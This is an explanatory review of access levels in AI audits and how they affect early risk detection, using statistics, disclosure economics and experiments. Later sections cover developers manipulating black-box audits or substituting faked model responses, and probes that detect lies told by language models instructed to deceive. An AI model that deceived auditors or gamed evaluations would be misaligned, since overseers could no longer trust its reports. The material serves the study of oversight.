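# Access to evidence in AI audits and its effect on risk management

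## What AI auditors need to see and how audits inform risk management

In an AI audit, someone outside the team responsible for an AI system systematically checks the system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own promises. The company or public body being audited is called the auditee. AI auditing borrows from finance, aviation and food safety, where outsiders have long read confidential records and reported to people who cannot see them.

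In AI, "audit" also covers a lot of less rigorous work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 publications on audits of whole AI systems and compared them with practice in aviation. In aviation, the auditor is external, the work follows a set standard, and a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. AI audits often don't meet these conditions, and nearly two-thirds of the publications proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one.

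An audit also requires judgement that a test does not. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, explain that a test produces observations, while an auditor must decide whether the observations are good enough to support a particular claim and state the limits of that support. Companies often test their own products and need not show the results to anyone outside the team. An internal audit department, by contrast, reports to the board and should have unrestricted access to the company's information, according to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. It counts as an auditor under the definition above, though outsiders may still doubt its independence.

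Unlike both, a government inspector has legal authority. Inspectors can typically demand entry or documents, and their findings can lead to a fine or an order. An auditor usually gives an opinion and leaves others to act on it.

### Who commissions an audit

The client may be the auditee itself. In 2020 pymetrics, a firm that screened job candidates for other companies, let outside researchers check whether its software lived up to the firm's commitment to fairness. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents this as a case of accountability done well. Staff at pymetrics briefed the researchers, supplied the information they requested and helped them with the code, so their evidence came through the auditee. The researchers concluded that the firm had passed, subject to stated limitations.

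A customer can also ask for an audit. For instance, a city government may want to know before buying a face-recognition product whether it works equally well on everyone. A regulator may also conduct an audit, or a law may require the company to hire an auditor.

Some audits have no client. The American news organisation ProPublica, for example, examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, and argued that its false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that the dispute shows why an audit needs clear criteria, because without them two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

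The labels for these arrangements are inconsistent. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, follow the convention that a company's check of its own product is a first-party audit, a check by or for a contractual partner is second-party, and a check by an ostensibly independent body is third-party, even if the company engaged that body. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee did not hire. The arrangement itself is a safer guide than the label. Auditor independence means that the auditee does not influence who does the audit, what they earn, what they examine, which evidence they get or what they publish.

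More independent auditors tend to have less access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically see everything inside the model, trusted outside auditors see some of it, and independent researchers and civil-society groups see only its outputs.

### The evidence

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring model that takes a job application and outputs "interview" or "reject", and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 press report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

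| Kind of evidence | Example for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | The decisions on 1,000 made-up applications |
| Model internals | The values the model computes while it reads a résumé |
| Training and test data | Ten years of past hiring decisions from which the model learned |
| Logs | A time-stamped list of last month's applications and scores |
| Change records | An entry showing that engineers moved the cut-off score in May |
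| Internal risk assessments | A memo from before the launch that rates the risk of sex bias |
| Incident files | A rejected applicant's complaint and the vendor's reply |
| Staff interviews | A recruiter's account of how often she overrules the model |

The list is much longer for frontier AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names more than thirty sources, including board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

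AI auditors need more than one kind of evidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and written procedures show how it plans to carry that out, but only interviews, incident records and technical evidence can show whether the controls work. Their example is Equifax, the American credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper but left known security holes open until attackers used them. An auditor who saw only the paperwork could have concluded that the company was managing its risks well.

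When auditors cannot get the technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. In the extreme case, an auditor can issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Logs and change records may also have been edited, so there is interest in tamper-evident records, which make later changes detectable.

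### Four levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor may see come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added their own term, outside-the-box access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. She might submit pairs of job applications that are identical except that one mentions a chess club and the other a women's chess club, and count how often the decisions differ. Labour economists test human employers in much the same way.

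Grey-box access also lets the auditor see part of the model's inner workings or deployment records, such as output probabilities or logs. Suppose the model invites everyone who scores above 0.50 to an interview. The chess-club application scores 0.91 and its twin scores 0.56, so both applicants get an interview and the black-box auditor records no difference. The grey-box auditor sees the gap in scores and can tell that the twin would be rejected if the vendor raised the cut-off to 0.60.

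White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes as it turns an input into an output). She can look for activations that change when "women's" appears, or calculate which other words would lower the score most. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a behavior the vendor had suppressed comes back.

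Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. With it, auditors might find that the model learned from the decisions of managers who mostly hired men, or that the vendor's engineers measured the gap in scores before the launch and did nothing about it.

Black-, grey- and white-box access form a ladder. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, divide it more finely, from the model's prediction to the raw score behind it and then through the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the calculation, from the output inward. Outside-the-box access stands beside the ladder, since an auditor can hold the weights and never see the training data. The reverse happens too. *Access Denied* (2025) describes auditors who have data that individuals donated but cannot reach the model or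 its outputs, and who must build a replica and measure that. (Usage is not uniform: Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, and they have proposed graded levels of assurance for frontier companies.)

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum. It undeniably shows the behaviour of the system itself, exposes no proprietary code, works on any kind of model, and can be used before the system goes into service. They concede that it doesn't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, but they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues counter that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so an auditor finds only the failures she thought to look for. Worse, a developer who knows the test can correct the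 answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw, as our vendor could by teaching its model to ignore chess clubs.

Companies have reasons to withhold access. Goyal and colleagues mention trade secrets and personal data, and note that even black-box access can help someone copy a model or extract its training data. So it matters whether an auditor has access as a favour or through an access right, which is an entitlement, by law or contract, to evidence that the auditee cannot refuse at will to provide. Raji and colleagues examined audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that each had some way to obtain confidential information, such as a power to enter premises and inspect records. Outside auditors of AI products have mostly had to negotiate for access.

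### Signs before harm and signs after it

Reactive risk management means finding and treating risks after an incident, complaint or press report has exposed them, while anticipatory risk management means doing so from early signs, before the risks cause harm. This distinction is an old one in industrial safety. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that too many organisations rely on failure data and therefore change things only after something has gone wrong.

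The guide recommends watching leading as well as lagging indicators. The Energy Institute's *Performance indicators* (2011) bases proactive monitoring on leading indicators and reactive monitoring on lagging ones. In AI audits, the simplest way to distinguish them is that a leading indicator is a sign that comes before harm, such as a near miss in a log, while a lagging indicator is the harm itself. The gap between 0.91 and 0.56 is a leading indicator as long as both applicants still get their interviews, whereas a qualified woman's rejection is a lagging indicator.

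HSE draws the line differently and classes near misses as lagging indicators, because they reveal a control that has already failed. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) shows that HSE's guide does not keep to a single definition, and he doubts that the distinction matters much. He is more concerned with whether events happen often enough to yield a meaningful rate. Where disasters are rare, a company has to count their more frequent precursors.

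Hopkins's main case is the BP refinery at Texas City, which exploded in 2005. BP had been tracking days lost to injury, which came mostly from falls and vehicle accidents. In the year before the explosion, the refinery had numerous fires and several hundred escapes of material. Hopkins argues that the injury figures did lag, but the main problem was that they measured the wrong hazard. He also distinguishes records of safety activity from records of results. A vendor can run every bias test on schedule and fail half of them, and an auditor who sees only the schedule would not know about the failures.

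*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, mostly require an incident report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights has to be reported only if death, injury or property damage follows.

Audits also don't guarantee early warning. Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective ones, which take place before release or test situations that have not yet arisen. HSE warns that audits can be too infrequent to catch rapid change. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, whereas high-risk areas are usually audited once a year.

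### From access to action

An audit's detection rate is the share of real problems that auditors find, and its false assurance rate is the share that they report as absent. Suppose auditors examine 100 biased hiring models, find the bias in 60, clear 25 and issue a disclaimer for the other 15 because they cannot reach a conclusion. The detection rate is 60% and the false assurance rate is 25%. Calculating either rate requires already knowing which models are biased, which is rarely possible outside an experiment. A high detection rate can also mislead, since an auditor could achieve it by flagging every model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore recommends that audit reports give detection performance together with how often the auditor flags problems that don't exist.

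Lead time is the interval between the discovery of a risk and the harm it would have caused. If the auditor finds the gap in scores on 1 March and the vendor planned to raise the cut-off on 1 June, the lead time is three months. Lead time is hard to measure because a successful repair prevents the harm that would mark the end of the interval.

The last measure is whether the company fixes what the auditor finds. Encouragingly, Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models and that developers dealt with them before release. But these arrangements were voluntary, and they cannot show what the developers would have done otherwise. Raji and colleagues warn that companies can ignore an audit or turn it into advertising. The face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test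 method, but an accuracy score does not address the legal actions the company faced over how it had gathered its face data.

The claim that access makes companies manage risk earlier therefore depends on three steps. Access affects what auditors detect, detection affects when a risk becomes known, and the timing affects what the company does. The claim fails if any step fails. In a hypothetical case, auditors detect 40% of faults, half of those discoveries come before harm, and the company repairs half of the faults it hears about in time. The company then repairs 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, of all faults early. If better access doubles detection to 80%, early repairs also double, to 20%, provided the other two figures hold. If the company repairs nothing, or every discovery comes too late, there are no early repairs at any level of access.

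Standard evidence formats, which specify in advance which records the auditee hands over and in what form, could strengthen the early steps of an audit by saving time and closing gaps in the evidence. The auditor's independence matters in those steps too, and when the auditor decides what to report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company which expects an independent review may invest in safeguards sooner, before any auditor has found anything. This effect still depends on the company believing that the auditor would be able to see what it had neglected.

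## Theory: why missing access delays the discovery of risks

Researchers cannot observe the same company over the same period both with and without an auditor on site, so much of the case for access rests on theory. Statistical theory shows how much evidence an auditor needs to detect a problem. A simple calculation of waiting times suggests why internal records can reveal a problem sooner than outside reports. Economists have also modelled when companies will open their records voluntarily and how they behave if they expect an inspection.

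### How much evidence is enough

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. If she presumes that a vendor's hiring model treats men and women equally, she can err by accusing a fair model or by clearing a biased one. She caps the risk of a false accusation, usually at 5%, and then tries to maximize power, the chance of detecting a bias of a given size if it exists.

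Suppose the model accepts 35% of men and 30% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 1,370 applications from each sex. The standard formula multiplies 7.85, a constant set by the power and significance level, by the combined variance of the two rates (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.4375) and divides by the square of the gap (0.05² = 0.0025). If the vendor provides only 100 applications from each sex, the power falls to about 12%, so the auditor would miss the bias about 88% of the time. An auditor who missed it and then declared the model fair would be giving false assurance.

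Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap of ten points (30% against 40%) takes only about 350 applications per sex. An auditor who is short of data will still catch large biases but tend to miss moderate ones. She also can't tell in advance how much data to request. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that any two of power, sample size and effect size (here, the gap) determine the third, and nobody knows the effect size at the start. A batch of records agreed before the audit may therefore be far too small.

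None of this obviously requires white-box access, since an auditor who can query the model freely can write the 1,370 applications per sex herself. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum mainly because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so an auditor can establish how the finished model behaves by querying it, but not by inspecting the data or procedure. Where a rule concerns outcomes, such as equal selection rates, they doubt that she needs stronger access, as long as she knows what the real applicants look like. In their view, a model is also easier to test than a hiring department, because its answers are faithful to its behaviour in practice, whereas managers could misreport whom they would hire.

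That last assumption is the weakest, because a company may be able to make its model behave differently for the auditor. Cen and Alur list manipulation among the problems they leave open, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large enough model can always manipulate a black-box audit while losing little accuracy.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines which side is at a disadvantage when evidence is scarce. If the auditor presumes compliance, weak evidence won't overturn that presumption, so the company has no incentive to hand over more than it must. If she presumes a violation, the company has to prove otherwise. With 100 applications per sex and an observed gap of five points against women, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between 18 points against women and 8 points in their favour. The company could not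 show that the gap is tolerably small, so it would want to supply more data. Presuming a violation would therefore encourage some of the disclosure that an access right would compel, but it would also fail fair models whose makers have too few records to prove they are fair. Cen and Alur leave the choice of presumption to the context, but they criticise New York City's law on hiring algorithms for demanding a "statistically significant" audit without specifying one, since a test can reject the hypothesis that a model is fair but can never confirm it.

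Seeing more detailed model outputs can reduce the amount of evidence an auditor needs, though not reliably. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated auditors who query a model one case at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough or they reach 4,000 cases. The models predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000, and the fairness rule allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between the sexes. For one model with a true gap of about nine points, auditors needed an average of 2,349 queries when they saw only yes-or-no predictions and 708 when they saw the raw numbers behind them.

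When the rule compared only men and women who earned more than $50,000, the advantage mostly disappeared. On one data set, where the true gaps were about eight points, auditors at every level of access often ran out of cases before reaching a verdict. The favourable result is also indirect, because the better-informed auditors compared average raw numbers as a stand-in for the gap in decisions that the rule limits.

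Sampling theory of this kind assumes that the auditor already knows which question to ask. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, consider auditors who choose each test in light of the previous results. One proven failure shows that a system isn't robust, but passing a set of targeted tests doesn't show that it is. They therefore test two opposing null hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that every sizeable subgroup of cases meets a performance threshold, and the auditor's is that her search will eventually find a subgroup that doesn't. Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means only that the model withstood this auditor's search. It supports a general claim of robustness only if her strategy would find a failure wherever one exists, and strictly speaking, only in the limit as her budget grows indefinitely.

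Such searches can require little data. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a rigorous conclusion with 20 observations, far fewer than 1,370 per group. So the main statistical benefit of internal access may be knowing where to look, rather than having more data.

An auditor with plenty of access can still miss a risk by measuring the wrong things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested face-recognition products, but Raji and colleagues report that for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. Until outside researchers published an audit, it overlooked that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, reach a compatible conclusion from a formal model of a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about an algorithm,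 such as a lender's. In the model, tools that explain the algorithm's average behaviour are generally inefficient, and the regulator does better with tools that target areas where her interests and the lender's diverge, such as racial disparities.

### Early signs and waiting times

Invented figures can illustrate how much sooner internal records might reveal a risk. Suppose an AI system produces 20 near misses a month, and each has a 1% chance of becoming an incident that the public can see. There are then 0.2 visible incidents a month, so outsiders wait five months on average for the first one. An auditor who reads a random 10% of the logs as they come in, and recognises half of the near misses there, finds 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 a month, so she waits one month on average. In about one case in six, a visible incident still occurs before she finds her first near miss.

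She has an advantage because she catches 5% of near misses and only 1% become visible. If she recognised one near miss in ten instead of one in two, both figures would be 1% and her access would save no time. Her advantage also depends on how often she visits. If she visits once a year and a problem starts on a random date, her next visit is at least six months away on average, which is longer than the outsiders wait. The near misses in the log also have to come from the same hazard as the eventual harm, unlike the injury figures that BP tracked at Texas City.

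Cen and Alur describe a case in which the delay lasted years. Around 2017, the algorithm that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave "reactions", such as the angry-face emoji, five times the weight of "likes". This amplified emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have pushed the company to justify the weighting or drop it.

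Outside access might have revealed the harm sooner, but an auditor in 2017 would have seen one number among many design choices, with little to show that it was the harmful one. Facebook had complete access to its own systems and still took two years to notice. The case is better evidence that outside access could have shortened the next two years, between the company's discovery and the public's, than that it would have led to an earlier discovery.

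It also raises a difficult question for the timing argument, which is why an outsider would be quicker than employees who already have the records. One answer is that employees may notice a risk but fail to get anyone to act on it. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed warnings from its own researchers about bias and misinformation campaigns. An outside auditor's warning is harder to suppress, provided she can report it to someone other than the managers who want it suppressed.

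Inspectors who have the right to inspect may not use it early. In their survey of other industries, Raji and colleagues observe that public inspectors lack the staff to examine everyone, so they tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk. An inspection that starts from a complaint will often come after harm, however good the inspector's access is.

Outsiders are least able to discover a model's risks when a company uses it only internally, because there are no customers to complain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that information about such use would let policymakers see emerging risks and let outsiders spot vulnerabilities the developer had overlooked. The paper accepts that developers may have legitimate concerns about releasing this information.

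### Why companies don't all volunteer

If good records are reassuring, companies that have them should be glad to show them. Economists have developed this intuition into a stronger result called unraveling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom, and Sanford Grossman developed the same idea at about the same time.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 show their grades. The others average 2.9, so anyone judging them will assume each has a 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by disclosing. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose as well. This continues until every student but the worst has a reason to disclose, and anyone who stays silent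 is assumed to have the lowest average.

By the same logic, AI companies would let auditors in voluntarily, but only if outsiders can verify what a company discloses, disclosure costs nothing, everyone knows that the company has the information, and the audience assumes the worst when a company discloses nothing. The company whose logs showed the fewest problems would then invite auditors in first, the next would follow, and outsiders would treat a refusal as a warning. Missing access would delay the discovery of risks very little.

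The easiest of these conditions to break is that disclosure costs nothing. In a model that the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published in 1983, a firm discloses only if the benefit exceeds a fixed cost. Suppose that showing one's grades has a cost of half a grade point. The cut-off is then 3.0, because students below it average 2.5, and a student with exactly 3.0 would gain only the half point that disclosure costs. Half the class therefore stays silent, and if the cost rises to a full point, everyone does.

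For an AI company, the cost of disclosure might be that a trade secret reaches a competitor. Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)* that such a cost makes silence ambiguous, because investors can't tell whether the firm is hiding bad news or has good news that it prefers not to release. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the value of the firm's future cash flows, and uses this to explain why managers disclose selectively. A company with alarming logs can therefore refuse access on grounds of secrecy and look the same as a careful company with valuable secrets. The model suggests that confidential inspection could help if it lowered the cost of disclosure. In the grades example, reducing that cost from half a point to a tenth of a point would lower the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.2, and only a tenth of the class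 would stay silent.

Protecting secrets is one innocent excuse for silence, and having no information is another. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information that they could disclose without hurting future earnings. His answer, in the version that Smith teaches, is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information to withhold. Suppose one student in five has no grades to show, through no fault of their own. Students with averages below about 2.6 can then hide among them, because the students without grades raise the average of the silent group. An AI company can do the same by replying that it never ran the test or doesn't keep those logs.

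Sometimes that reply will be true because the company has chosen not to test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that a seller will leave a product untested only if the law makes disclosure of the results mandatory. Sellers have no reason to avoid testing if they can withhold bad results, but they may prefer not to test if they must publish them. This is a serious problem for access rights that cover only existing documents. Letting auditors run their own tests avoids it, as does a law that requires testing as well as disclosure.

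Stiffer penalties for silence may not help either. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must compensate buyers if they discover that he withheld an estimate of the value of the asset he sold them. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. If so, the result may not apply to fines, which go to the state rather than to buyers.

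People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one participant could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. The informed participants disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many responders were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers and officials seldom get such feedback about an AI company's unpublished records.

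Real managers, however, disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear being sued for disclosing the news late. A company may therefore give auditors access voluntarily even when its records are unflattering, but it can also withdraw that access when its interests change.

### Expecting an inspection

The prospect of an inspection can change what a company does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a company as complying if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of compliance, ρ the chance of detection, F the penalty and L the other losses that follow. In its example of how to calculate ρ, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. Her chance of catching any particular deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit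 and about 69% over three annual audits.

Suppose that poor access halves the auditor's chance of finding the problem in a control she checks, from 80% to 40%. The chance that an audit catches the broken control then falls from 32% to 16%. If fixing the control costs $1 million and getting caught costs $5 million (both figures are invented), the expected cost of getting caught in one audit falls from $1.6 million to $0.8 million. That is less than the cost of the fix, so the company would leave broken a control it would have fixed under better access, although the law and the fine are the same.

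In that condition, a higher fine would work as well as better detection. But auditors also respond to incentives, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the result the "paradox of penalties". When the fine goes up, companies behave better, so auditors have less reason to inspect. Inspections then become rarer until companies are as tempted to break the rules as before. The rate of violations therefore depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards from inspecting.

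Suppose an inspection costs an inspector 2 units and catching a violator is worth 10. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 20% of companies are violating the rules, so the share of violators settles at 20%, whatever the fine. If poor access makes half of the inspections of violators fail, the share settles at 40%. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) likewise finds, in a model of AI developers, regulators and journalists, that the cost of investigating is a key factor in whether developers follow the rules.

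The paradox is weaker in practice. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* also reviews laboratory experiments in which harsher punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but deterred offenders more than the theory predicts, so fines evidently do some good.

A moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that have agreed to restrain their AI development and might secretly break the agreement. When the other side has 12 months to discover a breach, a chance of just under a third that it will do so is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. But a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Companies' payoffs differ from those of states, but the distinction between deterring and detecting violations applies to them too. Access that is good enough to deter a company that weighs the odds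 of being caught may be far too poor to catch one that has miscalculated or doesn't know about its own fault.

The company's beliefs about audits also matter. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who game an algorithm to get a better decision. It finds that when audits are hidden, people respond to their own estimate of the chance of an audit, which may be too low. Similarly, an access right that no auditor has ever exercised may have little effect on a company that expects to talk auditors out of using it.

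If the company does expect the auditor, however, it has a reason to look good on whatever she checks, which may not be what causes harm. If it knows which 8 of the 20 controls she'll examine, it can repair those and neglect the other 12, where she has no chance of detecting a problem. Choosing the 8 at random restores the 32% chance of detection for all 20. A vendor that runs its bias tests only in the week before the audit is likewise preparing for the audit rather than managing the risk. Logs for the whole year would expose this, as long as the vendor can't edit them.

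Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because the paperwork may be exactly what the standard requires. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social reports, where many companies seem to do the minimum needed to claim they were audited, and many auditors apply standards so general that their approval means little. More access would not change this, because a vague standard does not require the auditor to use it.

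Official audits can displace other scrutiny. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) models firms that test their rivals' products to get violators banned from sale. In the model, when a regulator starts testing, competitors test less, and firms may put less effort into complying. It is unclear whether AI companies would watch each other closely enough for this to matter, but journalists and researchers might also turn elsewhere if they thought an official auditor was already dealing with the problem.

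### What one would expect to observe

These arguments lead to different predictions. If internal records give early warning, auditors who read logs continuously should report more risks that have not yet caused an incident, and auditors who visit once a year should have a much smaller advantage. If deterrence works, companies should behave better as soon as an inspection becomes likely, and improve most in the areas they expect the auditor to examine. The disclosure models predict that companies with good records will volunteer most readily. If they do, a study of companies that agreed to an audit would make the industry look safer than it is.

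Only measurement can show how large these effects are. No model can determine, for instance, what share of the near misses in a company's logs an auditor would recognise. The calculations of power and waiting time also stop at discovery, and a company that learns of a risk in good time may still decide that the repair costs more than the harm.

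## Controlled experiments: what auditors find at different levels of access

In a real audit, nobody knows which problems the auditor missed. Experimenters can avoid this by planting the problems themselves, or by starting with complete data and withholding some of it. They can also give one auditor more access than another while keeping everything else the same. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, and the most direct tests of that argument date from 2025 and 2026. In these experiments, deeper access helped a great deal with some tasks and added almost nothing to others.

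### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues use a neural network, called a probe, as the auditor and train it to carry out one audit task. They vary three resources: how much of the model the probe has access to, starting with the final answer and moving inward; how many queries it can make; and how much computing power it has, measured by its size. They train a new probe for every combination of these resources and test it on cases that were not in its training data.

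The first task is to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and deliberately made some fairer than others, so they knew the true gap of each. The probes had to estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more of them. This supports Cen and Alur's view that black-box access is enough where a rule concerns outcomes.

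It also assumes that the answers are genuine. In the second task, the developer sometimes passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and the probe must detect the substitutions. The researchers measure success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

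When the probe had access only to the model's yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps traces of the case that the response came from.

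Those gains produce an average of only about 0.69, although this includes very small probes and probes with hardly any data. The developer also makes the task easier by handing over real activations from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers of activations would be harder than flipping an answer, but they don't test whether a determined developer could do it.

The third task is to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or as lies. In the training transcripts, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions.

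The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A company that gave a lie-detecting auditor access to that layer alone would therefore give her most of what she could use, at least for this kind of lie.

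Goyal and colleagues describe such trade-offs as an exchange rate between resources. They draw a curve through all the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If one curve includes both "much access, little data" and "little access, much data", the auditor can substitute one for the other. In the fairness task, extra queries easily make up for a lack of internal access. In lie detection, making up for it takes far more data, since access to one hidden layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. An auditor who sees only predictions cannot detect falsified answers better than chance, however many predictions she has.

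With a known exchange rate between queries and access, a company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead, and both sides would know roughly how many made a fair substitute. But a rate measured on one model may be wrong for another. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral 24B to 0.91 for Gemma 27B, and full access added 0.21 for Mistral and 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for the lack of access to the model's layers.

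The rate also holds only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on three other kinds, including cases where a model falsely denies knowing something after the user has stated a harmful intention. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it fell to chance for two of the models. More transcripts generally made these results slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds of lie. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when a model has been instructed to deceive, rather than when it is lying.

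If the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between their peaks catches about 93% of lies and wrongly flags about 7% of honest replies at an AUROC of 0.98. At 0.67, it catches about 62% of lies and wrongly flags about 38% of honest replies. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, the probe raises nearly eight false alarms for every lie it catches, even at 0.98.

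The study's design limits what regulators can take from it. The classifiers in the first two tasks have only five inputs, and the fairness figures come from contour charts that show the best of 64 runs, which overstates the probes' typical performance. The study also varied only the auditor's access to the values inside the model as it produces an answer, not whether the auditor could retrain the model, read its training data or see the developer's documents.

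### Data that the auditee has reduced or disguised

In the fairness task, the researchers drew the auditor's queries themselves, so the data were complete and clean. An auditor who relies on the auditee for records may get much worse data, sometimes for legitimate privacy reasons. *Access Denied* simulates the consequences with two prediction models. One predicts which parolees in the US state of Georgia will reoffend, using a data set of 25,835 people. The other predicts which low-income New Yorkers have public health insurance, using a data set of 221,702 people.

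The simulated auditor compared how each model treated different racial groups, first using the full audit data and then a damaged version. The researchers repeated this across 100 random splits of the data and recorded how often the estimate from the damaged data fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full data.

Small samples were the most predictable problem. When the true gap was seven percentage points against Black parolees, 25% of samples of 500 people and more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap in the opposite direction. An auditor with one of those samples could have reported that the model slightly disadvantaged white parolees.

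Missing columns are a more serious problem. If a company removes some of the model's inputs from the records to protect privacy, the auditor may run incomplete records through the model. Estimates became unreliable after the loss of only two or three of the least important inputs for the insurance model, and five to seven for the reoffending model. Where the true disparity was large, missing inputs made it look smaller. The auditor can count the records she has received, but she can't tell that a column is missing unless someone gives her a list of the model's inputs. So even a purely numerical audit may need some outside-the-box access.

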